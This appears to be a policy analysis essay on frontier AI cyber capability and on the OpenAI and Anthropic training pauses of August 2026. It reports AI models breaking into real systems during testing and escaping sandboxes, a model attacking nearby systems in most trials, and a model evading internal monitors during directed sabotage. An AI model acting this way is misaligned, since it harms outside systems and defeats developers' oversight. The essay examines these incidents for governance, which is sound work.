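Coding models show a much stronger connection between domains. OpenAI tests its models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system and retrieve hidden text. According to its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, GPT-5 solved 27% of them in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from OpenAI's Codex line of coding products, solved 76% in November.

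The hacking score nearly tripled in three months, and training for coding may well explain most of the increase. OpenAI's first model rated High in cybersecurity was almost certainly another Codex model, which supports this explanation. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was both newer and more specialised than GPT-5, so the comparison mixes at least two changes. A score for the ordinary GPT-5.1 on the same challenges would help to separate them. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and began planning as though each new model could reach High.

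Its models for security professionals allow a better comparison. Penligent, a security company, explains that OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol by training it further on tasks such as finding unknown flaws and writing exploits. It came out in August 2026. In November came GPT-6 Cyber, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) describes as a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra. Bot Mutiny also gives OpenAI's ExploitGym scores for the two Cyber models, which fit beside the scores that OpenAI published for the general ones:

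| Generation | General model | Cyber model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 30.3% | 32.1% | 1.8 points |
| GPT-6 | 42.4% | 48.5% | 6.1 points |

The new general model scored 12.1 points higher than the previous one. Specialised cyber training added 1.8 points in the first generation and 6.1 in the second. The new general model accounted for about two-thirds of the total rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Cyber, and the cyber training accounted for the other third. The older cyber model, from August, scored ten points below the newer general model, Astra, so Astra was the better choice for hacking in September.

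The true effect of the specialised training could be smaller or larger. OpenAI also made GPT-5.6 Cyber much less likely to refuse advanced security requests, so some of the 1.8 points may come from fewer refusals. But if only 65% of ExploitGym's flaws are exploitable, GPT-6 Cyber exploited about 75% of those and Astra about 65%, which makes the specialised model's advantage look larger. The scores also come from separate announcements, and any difference in time limits or harnesses would matter a lot for a gap of two points.

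Some of OpenAI's other figures for GPT-6 Cyber look far more impressive. It built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. But the two models differ in both generation and specialised training, and ExploitGym suggests that the new generation may account for most of the gain. Irregular's tests found a similar jump between the two general models, with no specialised version involved.

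The specialised cyber models also had the same danger ratings as their base models. GPT-5.6 Cyber was rated High, like Sol, and GPT-6 Cyber was rated Critical, like Astra, so the extra training did not push either one over a threshold that its base had not crossed. Consistent with this, OpenAI recommends its general models, with suitable safeguards, as the starting point for most defenders, and keeps the specialised ones for a smaller group.

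### Recalled facts and general skill

The biology filters removed far more of their target than Moonshot's cuts did. One likely reason is that the filters targeted knowledge of particular facts, while Moonshot was trying to reduce a skill that a model can practise on many different tasks. The result of a specialised virology experiment may appear in only a few papers, and if a filter removes them, the model has nowhere else to learn it. Exploiting a software flaw involves reading code, guessing how it fails, testing the guess and trying again, and a model practises most of this whenever it fixes an ordinary bug.

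O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and *propensities*, such as a tendency to write insults. They note that when other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were not reliably harder to misuse. They suggest this is because being toxic requires no precise information, whereas scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. Hacking is a skill rather than a propensity, but it is similarly hard to filter out if a model can learn it from a very large and varied body of text.

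The comparison between Kimi and the biology models is still rough. Moonshot changed only the later training of a very large model and tested it on practical tasks, while O'Brien and colleagues changed all the training of a small model and gave it a quiz. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap. Isolating the effect of knowledge and skill would require filtering both subjects from the same model's pretraining and testing each with both a quiz and practical work. Cybersecurity also includes many facts, such as details of known flaws, and a filter might remove those quite effectively while leaving the skill of finding new flaws.

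Biology also requires skills as well as knowledge. Virology troubleshooting probably falls between the two, because it requires both laboratory know-how that is rarely published and the ability to reason about what went wrong. Filtering should reduce the know-how much more than the reasoning. GPT-6 Astra improved at rebuilding biological software tools but gained little or no biological knowledge, which suggests that the agentic part of biology is closer to coding than to virology. A developer that wanted to limit that part would have the same trouble as Moonshot.

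AI research ability would be even harder to limit without limiting other abilities, because it consists largely of programming, running experiments and interpreting results, the abilities developers most want to sell and use themselves. Removing machine learning papers from the training data might leave a model without knowledge of recent methods, but it could look them up when needed.

So a developer can probably remove much of a model's recall of dangerous biology and leave its other abilities nearly intact. Domain-specific training looks considerably less effective at changing hacking ability. Moonshot's cuts removed around a quarter of one generation's gain, and OpenAI's specialised training added less than its next general model did. This gives some support to the contingent explanation for biology facts and to the deep explanation for practical skill, although that skill may carry over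 only to other kinds of computer work. Even for biology, the benefit of filtering depends on how hard the missing facts are to find, since a skilled agent with a search tool can look up anything that is a few queries away.

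## OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi's training because it was worried about hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI had a similar worry about its next model, Astra, but its response affected much more than cybersecurity training. It stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Around the same time, it paused some RL training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. This was close to a halt over a single domain, but Astra's hacking ability was only one of the reasons for it.

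### From the first warning to the release

In July, OpenAI models undergoing a test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

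On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Astra had played no part in the July incident. OpenAI paused all internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet new controls, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay the release.

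On August 18, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, as were many Astra jobs that hadn't yet moved to the more secure systems.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and judged the safeguards good enough for release, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released Astra with a system card on September 3, which was 27 days after the first warning.

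### Two causes

OpenAI later tied the two-week pause to the July incident. The system card gives the same order of events: OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after the incident, and again when it found that Astra might be Critical.

The dates fit this account. On August 18, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense but said the largest run "remains on hold". If the two weeks were over by then, they began no later than August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI hasn't published the exact dates, and ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described the pause as still to come. But in the week of August 7, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The two-week pause would probably have happened even if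 Astra had been mediocre at hacking.

OpenAI gave several reasons for the pause in its other statements. Its August 18 post cited the incident, the Astra finding and rapid progress in its internal research. The same day, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in an interview that another reason was that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes acted against their developers' intentions. Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview, suspects that this was the main reason.

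These explanations are compatible, because a model is most dangerous to its developer if it can break into systems and is inclined to. The incident was evidence about inclination, and Astra's test results about ability. Only the additional controls on Astra can be attributed to the cyber finding with much confidence, though the finding may also have lengthened the delay to the largest run, which was meant for a future version of Astra.

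### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time:

| Work that stopped | How long | What OpenAI required before it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | From the July incident, with a gradual return | A more secure way to run code, then a check of each job |
| RL on the latest models intended for deployment, including some Astra training | Two weeks | Hardened training environments and wider monitoring |
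| The largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements, with smaller runs to gather evidence of good behaviour |
| Astra jobs without the stricter controls | From August 7, with many still paused on August 18 | Compliance with the new controls |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on September 1 | No published condition |

OpenAI continued its work on customer products, other research and smaller-scale training. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

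The strictest controls applied to all work involving Astra and to cybersecurity work on OpenAI's other models. An Astra training run on mathematics had to meet the same standard as one on hacking, and had to wait if it didn't. A finding about cybersecurity therefore slowed general training too, although OpenAI hasn't published how many of the paused jobs were unrelated to cybersecurity.

The new monitoring could also slow OpenAI's work well after the pause. OpenAI now checks RL training and tests that use tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever the subject. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the monitored models use. With a fixed supply of computing, a ten-week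 run made up almost entirely of monitored work would take about twelve weeks, so monitoring could delay a long run as much as the pause did.

### Why hacking ability is a risk during training

Most dangerous abilities cause harm only when a person uses them. A model that knows a lot about viruses can't grow one inside a data centre, so keeping it from the public removes much of the danger. But a model that is good at hacking is already connected to computers during training, so it could do harm before it is released.

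Many RL tasks involve running code in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. If the model can find unknown software flaws, it may find one in the sandbox. Using it to break out might improve the model's score, for example by giving it access to the answers, and training would then reinforce the behaviour.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had anticipated a version of this. It warns that a model that can hack and act autonomously for long periods might get around sandboxes and monitoring, which would compromise "OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". This is a good argument for a broad response to a cyber trigger, because the developer also depends on sandboxes and monitoring to test and contain the model's abilities in biology and AI research. A Critical model might defeat them during a training run that has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

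OpenAI also tested whether its models would use their hacking abilities on systems outside their assigned task. It gave them the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, with other systems nearby that they could attack instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to access those systems in 56% of the tests. Astra, which has greater hacking ability, never did.

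That result is weak support for continuing with Astra. The system card warns that a model that didn't fail in these tests may still be unreliable elsewhere. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

### What OpenAI's own rule required

If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three categories, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

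The rule only requires OpenAI to specify adequate safeguards, which is easier than building them and showing that they work. When OpenAI announced stricter controls on August 7, it had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, and it continued the Astra work that met those controls. By the time it confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, it considered the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI therefore never halted all of Astra's development between those dates.

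OpenAI was stricter than the rule in one way, because it acted on a suspicion. If it had waited for proof, it would have worked on a Critical model under the old controls for more than three weeks.

OpenAI also decided for itself when the rule applied and when it had been met. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, overseen by a board committee. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, now that its models were reaching the levels the framework describes. There are good reasons to update old rules, but a competitor deciding whether to rely on OpenAI's promise to halt would have noticed that OpenAI could change that promise at any time.

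### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic had already withdrawn a similar promise on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This argument is more convincing for long pauses than for short ones. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in hacking had lasted four or five months, about ten times as long as OpenAI's pause in RL. A developer with that lead could stop for two weeks and still be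 ahead, but it might not be after a six-month stop.

The new policy keeps two conditional promises to delay. Anthropic would delay a "highly capable" model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. That delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. Anthropic would also delay if necessary to match its competitors' protections, but only if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, could make a strong safety case, so one competitor that couldn't would release Anthropic from this second promise.

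Neither promise would have helped much in a case like Astra's. The policy links "highly capable" to AI research, and its working definition is a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Its danger thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not cybersecurity. A model could be far better at hacking than Astra and still not trigger either promise if it fell short in AI research.

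### What rivals did in August

OpenAI's framework binds only OpenAI, so its rivals were free to carry on. On August 14, Anthropic published a risk report and held that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The report described an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5 and that staff were using heavily. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It is odd to continue as normal on weaker evidence, although Anthropic still rated the risks as low.

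On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had paused its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. It had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly stopped its own. The pauses followed incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing. Most of the RL had resumed by the end of August, with new software to detect and block escape attempts, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better detector.

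Anthropic had therefore probably stopped part of its training by the time it published the August 14 report. The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic had paused particular training environments over security failures while continuing to develop its models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses were more alike than they seemed. Both companies stopped some RL after their own models misbehaved, and both restarted most of it within weeks.

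*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic in early September as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause. Google, Meta and the other large developers had not announced one at that point.

### What one short pause reveals about agreed halts

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had called for a more formal approach by signing "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asked the US government to help build ways to slow AI development if it became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Axios described a consensus at the time that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

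Within weeks, two of them had done so to a small extent. A company can evidently stop some training without an agreement or being forced to, even while competing hard for customers. OpenAI also stopped only some jobs, and restarted them when they met certain conditions instead of on a fixed date. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed this approach, arguing that pacing is about giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. An agreed halt could work the same way.

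But the pause was a very easy test of a company's willingness to stop. It was short, OpenAI's next release was still on the way, and Astra took the lead in hacking anyway. Competitors had little chance to take advantage of it, because OpenAI apparently didn't disclose the pause in reinforcement learning until it was over.

The late disclosure would be a serious problem for an agreed halt, because each company needs to know that the others have stopped and have not resumed. Anthropic's pause also became public weeks after it began. In the same post, Anthropic revealed that it had frozen all changes to its main RL environments for about a month in April to repair faulty ones, which outsiders would have had no obvious way to detect. Liu reports complaints that people outside OpenAI couldn't check whether it had met its new standards. Some commenters suspected that a "safety pause" might become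 an excuse for a training run that had gone badly.

Neither company stopped because the other had. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal published by the research organisation GovAI, describes a system in which a developer pauses some of its work if its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then pause theirs while the first investigates. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work in this way, but nothing obliged other developers to follow. The proposal identifies antitrust law as a major obstacle, since competitors generally can't legally agree to hold back their products. This may be why Anthropic, when it called for coordinated pacing on August 31, asked for a mechanism that was "lawful" as well as verifiable and effective.

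Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards non-profit, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". On September 4, a group of state lawmakers similarly urged all the leading laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The hardest case for such a framework would be a company stopping for several months while its closest rival was only weeks behind, and neither company's pause in August was nearly that demanding.

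## Whom a halt should stop when one domain crosses the line

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves what to stop. A law or an agreement between developers would have to settle what a halt covers before anyone knows which company will trigger it or in which domain.

There are four main options. The narrowest is to stop only the lineage that crossed the threshold. A regulator could also stop every developer working at a similar scale, or stop the other developers only until they pass a test in the domain concerned. Or everyone could keep training but leave out whatever contributes to the dangerous ability. The right choice depends largely on how unevenly that ability is spread, both between developers and within each model.

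### Stopping only the lineage that crossed

A halt can apply only to the developer that crossed the threshold. The 2026 pause was mostly of this kind, since OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra. Such a halt works if no other developer is close enough in that domain to cross the threshold before it ends. Suppose the leader stops for six months and its closest rival is four and a half months behind, roughly Anthropic's lead in hacking earlier in the year. No developer trains a model past the threshold for the first four and a half months, but the rival does for the last six weeks, while the halt holds back only the leader. A two-week halt would end before the rival caught up.

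The most obvious error is to leave out a rival that has crossed the line or is about to. A regulator could also define the lineage too narrowly. For example, a September order that named only Astra would have missed GPT-6.2 Sol two months later. Distillation makes the lineage even harder to define, because a model that another company trains on the halted model's outputs may inherit some of the dangerous ability, even though it comes from a different training programme.

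Stopping a whole lineage also stops its training in mathematics, medicine and everything else. This is easier to justify when the dangerous capability is hacking than when it is biology, because a model that is good at hacking might escape its sandbox even while training on mathematics.

### Stopping every developer at a similar scale

Stopping every developer that had used about as much computing power as the one that crossed the line would let a regulator skip the testing, but it could also stop developers whose models are much worse at hacking. Meta's Muse Spark completed none of the attacks on CyScenarioBench in the same month that Claude Mythos Preview completed 29%, and a rule based on scale would probably have stopped Meta as well as Anthropic. Older open models give some support for such a rule, because their knowledge of dangerous biology and cybersecurity rose closely with training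 compute.

Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro share the same base model, but K3.1 Pro is far better at exploiting flaws. A rule that measured scale by model size or pretraining would have treated them as equals. To tell them apart, it would at least have to count the computing used for reinforcement learning.

*Coordinated Pausing* would have other developers pause "similar" models. It lists architecture, size, training data and compute as possible measures of similarity, but doesn't choose one or set a cut-off. The choice could completely change which companies have to halt. Compute would bring in most of the large developers. Training data, if an inspector could see it, might bring in only those that train heavily on code.

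The Frontier Model Forum suggests using compute only to decide which models to examine. The developer would then compare each one with a reference model to see whether it represents a material change in general capability relevant to the domain. The Forum proposes this for a company's own risk management, but it would also suit a halt, with the model that triggered the halt as the reference. Whether a developer had to stop would then depend on the results of the comparison.

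A halt based on scale alone risks stopping developers that have nothing to fix. It can also miss a small model with the right software around it, as Claude Sonnet 5's results with Booz Allen's attack harness showed.

### Letting developers test their way out

Under this option, a trigger at one company stops the others only until they pass a test in the same domain. This can work with almost any gap between developers, because each is judged by its own results, but only if the test can measure that gap. In April 2026, Google could probably have restarted quickly, because Gemini 3 Pro had scored zero on CyScenarioBench. GPT-5.5 would have been harder to judge, because it matched Mythos Preview on the saturated tests but was months behind on the more difficult ones.

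The main risk is that a model passes the test despite having the dangerous capability. Some testers used an early snapshot of Mythos Preview that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and Anthropic then gave its partners a much stronger version. A pass should therefore expire after a certain amount of further training. The tester would also have to switch off the safeguards, use a good harness and not treat a refusal as evidence that the model can't do the task.

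A common test looks most feasible in cybersecurity. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most companies base their cyber thresholds on versions of two abilities: substantially helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out whole attacks without human help. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of previously unknown flaws as an important marker. But the companies haven't agreed on how much help is "significant" or what counts as state-of-the-art security, so they could still reach different verdicts from the same results.

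Biology would be much harder, because nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle whether a model has crossed the line. The burden of proof would therefore matter more than the test. Several developers might never restart if they first had to rule out a crossing, but the halt might hardly stop anyone if developers could restart unless someone proved one.

### Restricting only the training that feeds the domain

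The mildest option lets developers continue general training but requires them to leave out the data and tasks for the domain that crossed the line. Because this disrupts each developer's work fairly little, a government could apply it to all of them at once. It works only if a model's abilities can develop unevenly, so that withholding material on one domain limits the model's ability in that domain.

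This seems largely true of specialised biology facts, at least in small models, but it is much less true of hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about three-quarters of its improvement after Moonshot removed the cyberattack material, and Anthropic says it never specifically trained Mythos Preview to write exploits. A ban on cybersecurity training would give false reassurance, because every developer could obey it and one of them could still cross the next cyber threshold a few months later.

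Inspectors would also have trouble enforcing the restriction. They would have to read the training tasks and decide, for example, whether repairing a memory error is coding or hacking. A narrow definition of hacking would change little, and a broad one could stop most of the training that makes a model useful to programmers. The restriction makes more sense alongside a halt on the lineage than in place of one. It would at least prevent specialised versions such as GPT-6 Cyber, which scored six points higher on ExploitGym than the general model it came from.

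### An example with three developers

A simple calculation shows how much the choice depends on whether crossings happen together. Suppose there are three developers and three domains, and over some period each developer has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in any given domain. If the crossings are independent, the chance that at least one developer crosses in cybersecurity is:

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

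With three domains there are nine possible crossings, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.9⁹ = 61%

If all nine move together, there is really only one event, and both chances are 10%. There are also two cases in between:

| How crossings occur | Chance of a cyber trigger | Chance of a trigger in any domain | Developers past the cyber threshold when a cyber trigger fires |
|---|---|---|---|
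| All independent | 27% | 61% | 1.1 of 3 |
| Each developer's domains move together, but developers are independent | 27% | 27% | 1.1 of 3 |
| Developers move together in each domain, but domains are independent | 10% | 27% | 3 of 3 |
| All together | 10% | 10% | 3 of 3 |

In the independent case, a rule that halted every developer whenever any of them crossed the line in any domain would stop the whole industry in about six periods out of ten. Most of the developers it stopped would not have crossed any line. When a cyber trigger fires, there is a 90% chance that only one developer has crossed, and on average 1.9 of the three halted developers have not. One developer's crossing also isn't evidence that the others are near the line, because each of them still has the same 10% chance of crossing as before.

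If all developers cross the threshold together, a rule that halts all of them stops nobody unnecessarily. Halting only one would leave two equally dangerous programmes running.

Reality is presumably somewhere between these cases. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the three developers' cyber crossings move together in a given period, and otherwise they are independent. A cyber trigger then fires in 19% of periods, and when it does, an average of 1.6 of the three developers have crossed. Slightly more than half of the companies stopped by a wide halt would therefore have crossed the line themselves.

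How linked the developers look also depends on the length of the period. In April 2026, Anthropic was clearly ahead in hacking, and over that month the developers looked independent. By the end of November, OpenAI had overtaken Mythos Preview and Moonshot had roughly matched Mythos 5, so over the year they looked much more linked. The independent rows are probably the better guide for a halt of a few weeks, and the linked rows for a halt of a year.

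The calculation so far assumes that tests are always right. Suppose nobody has crossed a line, but each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With three cyber tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. With nine tests across the three domains, it is 37%. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each alarm would cut the 37% to about 2%, although in practice the second test may be wrong in the same way as the first. Confirmation also takes time. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a finding about Astra.

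If developers reached dangerous capabilities at about the same time, other companies' results would be a useful check. An alarm at one company and clean results at two others would suggest that the alarm was false or that the other two tests had missed something, so it would be sensible to retest all three before halting anyone for long.

The example also gives a rough estimate of the effects of letting developers resume work once they pass a test. Suppose a halt lasts twelve weeks and a test takes three. In the independent case, the developers that haven't crossed the line lose about 23 weeks of work between them if everyone must halt, and about six if they can test. But if the test misses one in five models that have crossed, and all three developers have crossed, there is a 36% chance that at least one of the two rivals will pass and carry on.

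### The case for a wide halt

The most common reason to expect a crossing at one company to spread to others is general capability. Developers use similar methods, and their models keep improving at coding and long tasks, both of which help with hacking. If Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of those improvements, rivals are heading toward the same level whether they intend to or not. But they could take a month or a year to reach it, so a strong correlation between general capability and hacking across many generations of models is poor evidence that the second-placed developer must stop today.

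A lead of four or five months is less time than it might take to investigate a serious new danger, develop protections and check that they work. A narrow halt of that length could just change which company has the most dangerous model. But a government could also use that time to halt one lineage first and widen the halt later if the problem proves hard. It would need reliable information about unreleased models to do this, since the public learned about Astra only when OpenAI chose to announce it.

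Another reason to be cautious about exempting any developer is that a model that looks safely behind might, like Sonnet 5, catch up when given a good harness. But this is a better argument for testing rivals properly than for stopping them untested. A halt on training also does nothing about models already on sale, which users can connect to new harnesses at any time.

Developers can also add the missing training later. A company that is weak at hacking because it hasn't trained on security tasks could buy or build some, and a narrow halt would give it a commercial reason to do so. The halt could let rivals continue but forbid them to add training in the triggering domain. That might work for a while in biology, but Kimi improved at hacking without the cyberattack material, which suggests that ordinary post-training could be enough to improve that capability.

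A narrow halt may also discourage honest reporting. If only the developer that reports a crossing has to stop, each developer has a reason to test less thoroughly or to interpret borderline results in its own favor. Under a wide halt, competitors have to stop too, so a company that reports a crossing falls less far behind. But a developer that is already behind could declare a doubtful trigger to stop everyone ahead of it. Outside confirmation would reduce both problems.

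### The case against a wide halt

Developers train their models differently, and the models' capabilities differ too. In spring 2026, Google was close to the front in biology but far behind in cybersecurity, so an Anthropic model crossing the cybersecurity line would have been a weak reason to stop Google. Developers also protect their models differently. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. On this view, two equally capable models can carry very different risks, and halting both would be unfair to the more careful developer.

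Amodei is right about misuse, but safeguards on customer use do little about a model that might attack systems during its own training. Outsiders can rarely confirm that a company's training or protections are as different as it claims, so a developer that wants an exemption because of those differences should let someone check them.

A developer that has deliberately removed hazardous data has an even stronger claim to be exempted from a halt, and halting it would weaken the incentive to remove such data. But removing the data doesn't guarantee that the model loses the ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro still performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's newer ranges. An exemption should therefore depend on what the model can do after the removal. For an open-weight model, the test would also have to include retraining, since anyone who downloads the weights can try to restore the ability.

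A general halt would delay models for unrelated work such as medicine, mathematics and ordinary programming because of a danger in hacking. *Response to Coordinated pausing* points out that developers may fear falling behind competitors, so anyone asking them to accept the delay has to explain clearly what it is for. Security teams would also wait longer for better tools. These delays would do some harm, but less than it first appears, because a halt on training needn't withdraw the models that defenders already use. OpenAI kept its customer products and smaller training runs going throughout its own pause.

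Companies may not be able to arrange a wide halt by themselves. An article in Lawfare explains that if a court treated a coordinated pause as a restriction on output, the pause would be automatically illegal under US antitrust law, whatever its benefits. The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed, especially on how firmly the companies commit to it. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that a third party, such as an auditor that tests several companies' models, could reduce this risk by notifying the other companies when one company's model fails. A law requiring the halt would solve the problem more completely.

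Such a law would still bind only domestic developers, so if the United States halted its own over hacking capabilities, Moonshot and DeepSeek could continue. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and less advanced algorithms and models to steal. That is plausible for developers that rely on American progress, but it is less reassuring when an open-weight model is only about five months behind, since a rival not subject to the halt could close much of that gap with its own work.

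When one developer's model crosses the cybersecurity threshold, these arguments support quickly testing all developers' models more strongly than they support stopping all developers. The arguments are less clear for biology, where a test that finds no dangerous capability is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Existing rules mostly require neither response.

### What company frameworks say about rivals

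OpenAI's framework could let the company loosen its own requirements in response to a rival, rather than extend a halt to other developers. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

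One domain would presumably be enough to trigger this clause, since a system can be high-risk in one domain alone. The clause binds only OpenAI, which could relax its protections if a rival crosses the line. This makes some sense, because restricting OpenAI's hacking model prevents less harm if anyone can already use a competitor's. But a rival's careless release in cybersecurity wouldn't justify loosening protections in biology, so any adjustment should apply only to the domain where the rival crossed the line. The clause may not last, since Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

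Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, with its "Commitments Related to Competitors" in an appendix. Besides the two conditional promises to delay, the policy that replaced the old pause commitment includes a promise, GovAI reports, to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and Anthropic can adopt them at a similar cost. Anthropic now presents some expensive measures, such as high security for model weights, as recommendations for the whole industry. A rival's better safeguards could therefore improve Anthropic's, but a rival's cyber trigger wouldn't by itself stop any of Anthropic's training.

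### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a rule under which one domain is enough to stop a model. Companies that sign it agree to assess four kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must judge each risk separately as well as the overall risk, and they agree not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. An unacceptable cyber risk would therefore be enough to stop a model, even if its biological risk were acceptable. Automated AI research has no category of its own, though it can contribute to loss of control.

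Each signatory's duties under the code apply to its own models. If OpenAI found an unacceptable cyber risk in Astra, the code would not require Google to stop anything. Google might have to reassess its own model if the finding revealed a danger it had overlooked, but that would be a separate judgement.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI 2026), explains how the company meets the code and California's frontier AI law. Its processes apply to models released to the public. In some cases they also apply to models that OpenAI uses only internally, but for the risk that a model gets around oversight. Astra was still unreleased in August 2026, so these processes would have covered it mainly because it might escape control. An unreleased model that was dangerous only in biology might fall outside them.

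In August 2026, the EU gained powers to inspect models due for release in the bloc, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Restricting market access can keep a dangerous model from European customers, but it doesn't stop a company from training the next one outside the EU.

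### The American bills

No American law provided for a single-domain halt in early December 2026, but several proposals would give the government power to stop a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most comprehensive, the MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER Acts. The AI Kill Switch Act, an earlier and narrower proposal, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the terms.

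| Proposal | Power to stop a model | Is one domain enough? | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency | Probably | The company that runs the model |
| Anthropic's draft | The government could block release or use | Yes | The developer of the dangerous model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The government could block a dangerous model | Probably | The developer of that model |
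| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Probably | Every developer of advanced models, one model at a time |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary could block a model, and regulators could limit the growth of capabilities | Probably | The developer of a blocked model, or any frontier developer given a limit |

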